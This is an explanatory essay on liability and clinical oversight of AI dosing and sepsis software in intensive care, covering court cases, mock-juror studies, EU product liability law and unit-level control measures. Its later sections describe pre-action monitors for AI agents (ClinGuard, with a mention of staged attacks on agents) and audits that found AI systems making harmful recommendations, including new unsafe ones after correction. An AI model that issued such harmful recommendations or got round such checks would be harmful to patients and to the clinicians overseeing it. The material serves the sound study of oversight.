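In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) looked at software in general, not only AI. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries, some from outside healthcare. In one, *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing drug-management screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they had not. In another, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly. The lawsuit named physicians,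 a technician and the clinic.

The court decision closest to a case about an AI recommendation is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, from Alabama in 2023. A 29-year-old man had heart tests at a clinic after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's screening software rated his heart ultrasound as normal, and he died within weeks of a different congenital heart condition. Mello and Guha write that the claim against his doctors went forward on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the software's result. But according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the Alabama Supreme Court revived that claim for a procedural reason, because nobody had properly presented it to the lower court. The ruling therefore does not establish that relying on the software was negligent.

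The negligence claim against the developer failed, partly, according to Mello and Guha, because a licence agreement left final decisions to the physicians. But a fraud claim over the developer's description of its programme survived.

### How potential jurors judge a doctor

Because there are few court judgments to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could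 have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. The study included German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| AI advice and the doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
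|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and chose an unusual dose instead. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it did not make the doctor look better, although the legal analysis suggests it should protect her. Among Americans, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, so an effect measured once may not last.

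These ratings are an imperfect guide to jury verdicts. Participants heard no competing experts, and Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey because they failed comprehension checks. Most real claims also settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers consider what a jury would probably decide.

A second group of experiments concerns radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI with more than 1,300 participants. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a lung abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

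| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI had missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI had missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI had found the bleed | 72.9% |

When AI had found the lung cancer and the radiologist had not, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards the radiologist. This could matter for sepsis alerts, most of which are false. A unit that has measured how many of its alerts are false can give the court that figure.

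The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected jurors' judgements. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, but the earlier reading showed an independent judgement.

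By analogy, the night doctor's plan of 0.12, which she entered before asking for advice, might help her in court. However, none of these experiments concerns intensive care. Unlike the scan a radiologist rereads, an ICU patient may deteriorate during the second look. Jurors might forgive a doctor who had three minutes in the middle of the night, but no one has tested this.

### Claims against the software's maker

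A patient may prefer to sue the company that made the software. This is difficult in the United States, partly because most courts have hesitated to treat decision support software as a product. Patients also have to identify a specific design flaw, since a wrong output alone is not enough. A log showing which inputs led to the output could help them find the flaw.

European law is about to become more favourable to patients. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A sepsis model that a hospital installed in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1985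 rules, at least until its maker changes it substantially.

The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which a court presumes that a product is defective:

- the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
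- the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

The Directive's preamble gives missing logs as an example of the second situation, if the law required the product to keep them. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

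Suppose the night doctor had accepted the 0.20 and the extra noradrenaline had injured the patient. The patient's lawyers could ask the supplier for the inputs, the software version and a copy of what the screen displayed. If these showed that the software had used a six-hour-old lactate without warning anyone, the lawyers could argue that the software was defective. If the supplier refused to hand over the log, the court would presume a defect. The supplier could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the doctor for missing the old result.

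This would not help if the log no longer existed. Patients generally have three years to claim under the Directive, counted from when they knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. It is unclear whether a court would presume a defect if a supplier had lawfully deleted the log before anyone asked for it.

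The Directive covers manufacturers, so a claim that the doctor or hospital was careless still depends on national negligence law. But a university hospital that builds a deterioration model for its own ICU may count as a manufacturer.

### The nearest person and the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the person closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

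Holm and colleagues describe a junior emergency doctor whose department's guideline tells her to use an AI system for patients with chest pain. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a plausible diagnosis a 76% probability, so she starts the recommended treatment, which turns out to be dangerous for the patient's real condition. She may be legally negligent if a specialist would have made the right decision. But Holm and colleagues say she was "set up" for the error, because the hospital gave her little time and told her to trust the software.

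Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Contracts can also make physicians more liable, as with the licence in the Alabama case. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most American states when an AI tool contributes to harm.

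One reply to Elish is that clinicians already answer for how they use fallible tests and devices. An anaesthetist who treats a false blood pressure reading is responsible for failing to check the catheter, even though she did not build the monitor. Negligence law also requires only reasonable care, so she should not be found liable if the error would have fooled most competent colleagues.

This reply is persuasive when the clinician could realistically have checked the advice. A doctor who doubts a lactate result can repeat the test within minutes. She has no equivalent test for a recommended noradrenaline dose, and she may not know how often the software is wrong. The comparison is even weaker for a closed-loop device that has changed the infusion before she looks at it. It would be fairest to hold her responsible only for what she had the information, time, competence and authority to prevent.

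*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. The association also wants hospitals and vendors to be responsible when they require a particular tool and it causes harm. This would put more of the liability on those who choose and design the software, but a complete shield would weaken a doctor's incentive to question a dangerous dose. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome.

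### Nurses who carry out the order

At 03:18 a nurse changed the pump to 0.14 on the doctor's order. A court would compare her with a reasonable nurse, who would carry out an ordinary order but question one that was clearly dangerous. She may not know that AI influenced the order. If she does know, she may wrongly assume that the doctor and the software each checked the dose independently.

American hospitals usually employ their nurses and therefore have to pay for the nurses' negligence, but this payment does not protect a nurse from disciplinary action. Many doctors in these hospitals are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

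A nurse can also face blame when the software gives no advice. In a hypothetical case from Mello, a hospital uses a tool that checks patients for sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk reaches 25%. The tool replaced a less accurate check that nurses did at the start of each shift. One patient has unusual vital signs because of earlier illness and recent surgery. No alert sounds, and by the time the nurse notices how ill he is, he cannot be saved.

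Mello asks whether the nurse should have watched him more closely, whether the hospital should have kept the old check, and what it had told nurses about the tool's performance. Somebody also chose the 25% threshold. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls such a choice an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly accepts responsibility for justifying it. A log could show that the software was running and gave no alert, which would help the nurse. To judge the hospital, the family would also need the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold.

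### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without asking who was at fault. A patient would have to show only that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. A central fund would pay, and could then try to recover the money from the developer if the software was to blame.

As AI gets better, following it becomes more reasonable, so a patient harmed by one of its rare errors finds it harder to prove that the doctor was negligent. Fewer patients may be injured, but those who are could be less likely to receive compensation.

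New Zealand has compensated people for personal injuries through a public scheme since 1974. From 1992 until 2005, the scheme required patients to show medical error. It now covers treatment injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's existing condition. Claims handlers gather the evidence, and patients can appeal.

The main objections to a no-fault scheme are cost and the loss of deterrence, since doctors and hospitals may be less careful if nobody sues them. In intensive care, it is also hard to say which outcomes are unexpected. A man with septic shock may die of his illness even if he also received the wrong dose. A no-fault scheme would spare his family from proving negligence, but somebody would still need the record to decide whether the treatment harmed him.

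### Careful judgement or an ignored warning

If the man in the 03:12 case died, his family's lawyer could use the log to argue that the software had recommended more noradrenaline and the doctor had ignored it. The radiology experiments suggest that this argument could damage her defence. She could answer by pointing to her note about the old lactate and to the logged rise in his blood pressure after her order.

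The record protects a doctor better if it covers other patients too. Dismissing a true alert looks like a serious lapse, but it looks less serious if the log also shows how many false alerts she had to deal with. The log can clear her completely if it shows that the hospital withheld the alarm from her, as the Bern unit does during the first hour.

The record can also show real carelessness. A doctor who accepts 40 recommendations within two seconds each, without opening any charts, will find it hard to claim that she reviewed them. That is bad for her but fair to her patients, and a hospital should not design its records to hide such carelessness.

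Fear of such evidence could lead doctors to agree with advice they doubt. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have a reason to go along with AI, because others will hold it against them if they disagree and are wrong. His colleague Michael Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. But their experiments measured jurors' reactions, not doctors' behaviour. Doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped many safe recommendations as well as unsafe ones, which suggests they did not agree automatically, though none of them risked a lawsuit.

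Doctors might also write less, to give lawyers less to use. There seems to be no evidence that AI logs have this effect, and professional advice favours fuller records. Mello recommends documenting the AI's inputs, outputs and version, and the clinician's reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. A June 2026 commentary in Physicians Practice predicts that records will have to show how the clinician reasoned about the AI's recommendation.

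Writing less is also a poor defence when the software keeps its own log. If the night doctor left out her reason, the family's lawyer would still have the recommended 0.20, the 0.14 she ordered and the three minutes between them. She would then have to explain the difference from memory, perhaps years later.

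## How can a unit organise oversight day to day?

The night doctor would depend less on her memory if her unit had settled, before switching the software on, which decisions need a written reason and who reads those reasons afterwards. In a 2025 international consensus on AI in critical care, published in Critical Care, Cecconi and colleagues warned that introducing AI without a structured approach to implementation, evaluation and control could harm patients. A unit still has to work out most of the detailed rules itself, from experiments on individual doctors and from experience in other specialties.

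### Running the software unseen

In a silent trial, as in the AI Clinician's shadow mode, staff do not see the software's output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Over six months, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions, and the team then compared its predictions with what happened. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial of a chest X-ray tool by an NHS team. That team used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare the safety case, the document that explains why a hospital considers new software safe to use.

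A silent trial shows how accurate a model is on the unit's own patients, whether it works worse for some groups, and how many alerts it would produce at a given threshold. The hospital can then recalibrate the model, change the threshold or delay using the model (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). If a unit finds 24 false alerts for each true one, it can take one of these steps before nurses have to answer the alerts.

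One ICU may need a long trial to learn this. If *n* patients develop sepsis and the software flags a share *s* of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

Suppose a unit admits 600 patients a year and 20% develop sepsis (invented figures). After five months it has 50 cases. If the software flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 200 cases, or 20 months, and the supplier may well have changed the model by then. Several units running the same version could pool their results.

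*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported statistics such as the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patient's actual condition. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". An ICU would make this mistake if it judged a sepsis model by billing codes. It would do better to have two senior clinicians read a sample of the notes and decide when each patient became septic.

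A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to a model's advice, because they never see it. Kildal (2026) explains in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that a group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and the University of Cambridge therefore plans to combine silent running with simulation. The group's first test case is extubation, the removal of a patient's breathing tube, and it will study clinicians' decisions with and without AI support. A unit could collect the worst advice its model gave during the silent trial and use it as the planted errors in a simulation. These errors would be more realistic than the gross overdoses that researchers invented for the Imperial experiment.

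Silent running also raises an ethical problem, since the model may flag a patient whose sepsis clinicians do not recognise for another six hours. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates informed consent and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better for patients). Keeping the alerts hidden is defensible while nobody knows whether they help, but less so as evidence accumulates. The unit should set an end date and decide in advance who will review the results before then.

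### Choosing which tasks to hand over

A unit also has to decide what the software should do. For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, a study from Zurich, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) watched intensive care staff for 30 morning shifts and divided their work into six core tasks. They then asked data scientists how much of each task AI should take over, using a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's earlier answers in between. They also interviewed 61 ICU clinicians (25 doctors and 36 nurses).

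| Task | Data scientists' choice | Agreement | What clinicians wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | AI works alone and people step in when it fails | 72.7% | A system so reliable that nobody has to watch it |
| Documentation | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 90.1% | To check the text for errors |
| Analysing medical data | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 100% | To decide whether to follow the advice |
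| Prescribing | AI assists and people are always needed | 90.1% | No treatment started by the software itself |
| Diagnosis | AI assists and people are always needed | 90.1% | The final decision, with each patient seen as an individual |
| Talking with patients | No useful role for AI | 90.1% | Human contact, and more time for it |

The percentages are less reliable than they look. The paper reports 19 experts, but a single expert counts for 9.1%, which suggests that only 11 answered. If so, eight of the 11 agreed on monitoring, after three rounds in which they could see the majority view. The clinicians were interviewed and never voted on a level, so their agreement with the data scientists is the researchers' interpretation of what they said.

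The groups differed most over diagnosis. Among the data scientists, 47% thought AI should not be used for it, partly because of bias and partly because it might undermine doctors' sense of who they are. No clinician raised the second concern, and all of them accepted AI in diagnosis if they kept the final decision.

Monitoring is the one task for which both groups preferred a machine that works alone. One nurse explained that with existing systems she watches both the patient and the AI, which she called "a double effort". Her point is sound, but it holds only if the software is reliable, which most ICU software has not been shown to be. One data scientist was relaxed about occasional failures because "it's not that patients will die from this", but in an ICU they might.

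Bienefeld and colleagues turn their results into a decision chart. If the system is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical concerns, it can work alone. If it is less reliable, people should share the task with it, provided they can interpret its results or somebody else is accountable for them. If neither condition holds, the unit should not use it. They add that when people cannot properly check a very reliable system, removing the human check may be safer than keeping a nominal one, which takes time and mainly provides someone to blame.

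Reliability is hard to prove. If a unit reviews 300 recommendations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed). In the 12-bed unit with 72 recommendations a day, 1% is about five errors a week. A unit that cannot rule out that error rate should have a person make the decisions and give her enough time to do so.

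### Who may reject the advice and who may switch it off

Liu and Liu suggest writing an "automation scope of practice" for each tool, much as a hospital defines what a newly qualified doctor may do alone. The document states what the tool may do and under what conditions. When those conditions fail, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the tool's actions. For example, a unit might let the noradrenaline software prepare orders only if the patient has a working arterial line and a lactate result less than two hours old (an invented limit). At 03:12 the lactate result was six hours old, so under this rule the software would only have shown a suggestion.

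Staff also need written permissions that set out who can reject the tool's advice, switch it off and restart it. Any clinician looking after a patient should be able to reject advice for that patient. The nurse at the pump, for example, could keep the infusion at its current dose while she calls the doctor. Switching the tool off for the whole unit is a bigger step, but the senior doctor or nurse on shift should be able to do it, including at night and at weekends. Only the tool's named owner should be able to restart it, after finding out what went wrong. Stopping should be easier than restarting because the unit managed without the software before. The exception is a closed loop, where the software controls the infusion itself, so whoever stops it must be ready to take over.

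*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends similar arrangements for that specialty, with an accountable owner, explicit rules for overrides and a plan for going back to the old way of working. The owner should be one person. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT, an Australian digital health publication, that hospitals often split responsibility between technical, operational and clinical leaders, and that this ambiguity is a clinical risk.

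### Second opinions and handover

With 72 recommendations a day, doctors would call a senior colleague about 26 times if they asked for second opinions as often as they did about safe advice in the Imperial simulation. The unit could instead require a second opinion only when a doctor intends to follow advice that would at least double or halve the current dose. If that applied to 5% of recommendations (an invented figure), there would be about four calls a day. Under this rule, the night doctor would have had to call at 03:12 if she had wanted to raise the dose from 0.10 to 0.20.

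The senior colleague should hear about the patient and name a dose before hearing what the software recommended. Otherwise the colleague, like the first doctor, may just move partway towards the software's dose instead of giving an independent opinion.

Handover creates a different risk because advice can lose its qualifications as it passes from one doctor to the next. "The software suggested 0.20, but from an old lactate" can become "the software wants him on 0.20" by the afternoon. The outgoing doctor should first give the current dose and her reason for it, then the recommendation, its weakness and anything still outstanding, in this case the repeat lactate. She should also say if anyone has muted or paused the software for that patient, because her colleague may otherwise find the silence reassuring.

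### When the tool fails

A sepsis tool that has crashed sends no alerts, so staff can mistake the failure for a quiet night. If a model runs every five minutes, as BEACON does in Bern, the screen could show a warning after three missed runs. A unit can also compare the number of alerts with its silent trial. If the software averaged ten alerts a night in the trial, a night with none is a reason to call the technicians.

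The failure plan has to specify what staff do instead of using the software. In Mello's hypothetical case, the hospital had dropped its nurses' manual sepsis check when it introduced the software, so it had nothing to go back to. A unit that keeps the manual check as a backup needs to practise it occasionally, or nurses who join later will never have done it.

Software that keeps running but gives worse advice is harder to notice than software that stops. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that changes in patients, devices, coding systems and incoming data can alter a model's behaviour even if nobody modifies the model. For example, a new laboratory analyser could report lactate in different units. One inexpensive safeguard is to run the same 20 old cases through the whole system after each change to the laboratory, the monitors or the software. If the recommended doses differ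 from last time and nobody can explain why, the tool goes back to running silently.

### Matching the paperwork to the urgency

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with an audit afterwards for administrative tasks and stronger control beforehand for treatment. In intensive care this principle runs into trouble, because the riskiest decisions are often the ones with the least time for control beforehand. A unit has to consider urgency as well as risk. One possible scheme is this:

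| Situation | What the clinician records | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest or sudden collapse | Nothing until the patient is stable | The team, before the shift ends |
| Large dose change in a patient who is stable enough to allow a pause | One line giving the reason, whether or not she followed the advice | A colleague, for a sample of cases |
| Small dose change | Nothing | A colleague, for a small random sample |
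| Refusing an ICU bed or limiting treatment | Full reasons in the notes, with a second clinician's view | A senior doctor, for every case |

In all four situations, the system automatically stores the advice, the readings it used and the pump changes. After an emergency, the doctor should write down what she remembers before she looks at the log, because it can easily fill gaps in her memory with things she didn't notice at the time. The review in obstetrics and gynaecology describes the purpose as "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation".

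Reviewing a decision the same day may still help the patient. A review at a monthly meeting can only help later ones.

### Reviewing accepted advice too

Published studies contain little about how hospitals oversee AI once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports a review of 12 studies, none of which described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after deployment. This doesn't justify Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, because a study may not have reported what the hospital did. The article also doesn't name the review, so readers cannot check which hospitals or specialties it covered. A related figure is better documented. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only five of the 18 studies reported using a formal framework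 to introduce the tool.

Units that monitor their software will probably start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, because it is easy to count. On its own, it is of very little use. The table shows two invented units that each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Invented figures | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
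| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Right advice accepted | 880 | 810 |

A unit cannot judge its oversight by the rejection rate alone. Two units could each reject 10% of recommendations, even if doctors in one catch most of the errors and doctors in the other do no better than rejecting at random. A fall from 10% to 5% is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking the recommendations.

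Poursoltan and colleagues also point out that agreement can reflect either justified reliance or overreliance. They want someone to judge the disagreements too, rather than assume the human was right. In a study they cite, language models extracted hospital quality measures from patients' charts, and nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the human reviewers were human errors.

To tell unit A from unit B, reviewers have to check accepted recommendations, where the undetected errors are. Suppose a unit reviews 20 of its 100 rejected recommendations each month and 30 of its 900 accepted ones. Each accepted case in the sample represents 30. If two of the 30 reviewed are wrong, the estimate is 60 wrong recommendations accepted that month, but with so few cases the true number could be anything from seven to about 200. Six months at the same rate (12 wrong out of 180) would narrow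 the range to between about 30 and 100 a month. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 50 cases takes a little over eight hours a month, and someone's job plan has to include that time.

Reviewers need a workable definition of "wrong" advice when nobody knows the ideal noradrenaline dose. They can ask whether a competent colleague could have defended the advice on the information available at the time. They should answer before they learn whether the doctor accepted the advice or how the patient did.

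Other useful measures include how long staff take to act on a true alert, how many hours the tool was down, and how much follow-up work it generates. As with the hypotension alerts, successful treatment can make correct alerts look false. If 60 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the alerts prompt staff to prevent this in 30 of them, only 30 will deteriorate. The share of alerts that look correct then falls from 60% to 30%, and a unit that mistook this for a failing model might switch off a useful tool.

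### Fixed rules before an action

Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards is too late if an AI agent can place orders itself. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate program that checks each action before it happens. The language model drafts the action, and the program compares it with fixed, versioned rules and a frozen copy of the patient's data.

The proposal must pass five gates, which check in turn whether the agent has permission, whether each claim points to source data, whether the action follows the hospital's policies, whether it is complete and consistent, and whether a named person is responsible for it. ClinGuard then approves the action, sends it back for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. If the results get worse, the system automatically reduces what the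 agent may do alone.

Fixed rules are attractive because they apply consistently at any hour. A rule against basing any dose on a lactate measurement more than two hours old would have stopped the 0.20 dose at 03:12. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and no rule would have accounted for the patient's warm hands.

So far, Wu and colleagues have only demonstrated ClinGuard on past American hospital records, for the task of arranging discharge to a nursing facility. They do not claim that it improves safety or saves work. They also describe an earlier system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks on AI agents but was never tested on harmless messages, so a program that blocked everything would have scored just as well. Before an ICU applied rules like these to vasopressor orders, it would need to know how often they delay a dose the patient needs.

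### Auditing each step of a case

Most case reviews begin with a bad outcome, so they can miss unsafe steps towards a correct diagnosis, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. Their audit procedure, ClinTraj, replays a past case in stages and gives the AI only the information available at each stage. A language model rates every test, treatment and plan for potential harm and, separately, for whether it was clinically acceptable. Physicians rate a sample to correct the model's figures.

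The audit covered 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 to an American one, and 108 written cases from several specialties. Among runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% in the Chinese admissions, 76.2% in the American admissions and 39.6% in the written cases included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. A unit that reviewed only cases with a wrong final diagnosis would have missed these decisions. Most failures in the Chinese cases were omissions of urgent actions or conclusions reached too early.

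The second part of ClinTraj tested different responses to 150 first errors by the AI. Rejecting the decision and telling the AI to reconsider, without further explanation, resolved 24.8% of the errors. Explaining the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%. But after a full explanation, the AI made a new potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a rejection alone. A doctor who has just corrected an AI should therefore check its next few suggestions more carefully than usual, even though she will probably be inclined to check them less.

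These were replays, so no patient was harmed and no clinician was supervising under pressure. The harm ratings describe potential harm, on which the language model and the clinicians disagreed most. An ICU can't use these results to estimate how often its own software would go wrong. The method is more transferable than the percentages, particularly the practice of rating each decision on what was known at the time.

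Chen and colleagues also cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. If a similar share got through in an ICU, reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations would be among the best uses of the unit's time.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Every fallback in the unit's plan depends on staff still being able to do the work themselves. The best-known clinical evidence that they may lose this ability comes from gastroenterology. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months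 before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a video is also a different skill from managing septic shock. But the doctors had years of experience and the fall appeared within months, which should worry any unit that relies on senior doctors to notice when the software is wrong.

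Anaesthetists get less practice at giving propofol by hand when a closed-loop system gives most of it. Bienefeld and colleagues mention the crash of Air France flight 447 as a warning of how hard it is for people to regain control after a shift from manual work to supervision. They also observe that complex systems can increase the need for skilled staff, so a hospital that bought the software to save on skilled staff may end up needing more of them.

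A unit could set aside one round a week on which doctors record their own doses before seeing the AI's recommendations, with a senior colleague reviewing a few of them. This keeps the skill in use, and over a year the records would show whether unaided decisions were getting worse. Residents need this practice most, because they will replace the consultants who now give second opinions and, unlike those consultants, may never have dosed noradrenaline without software.
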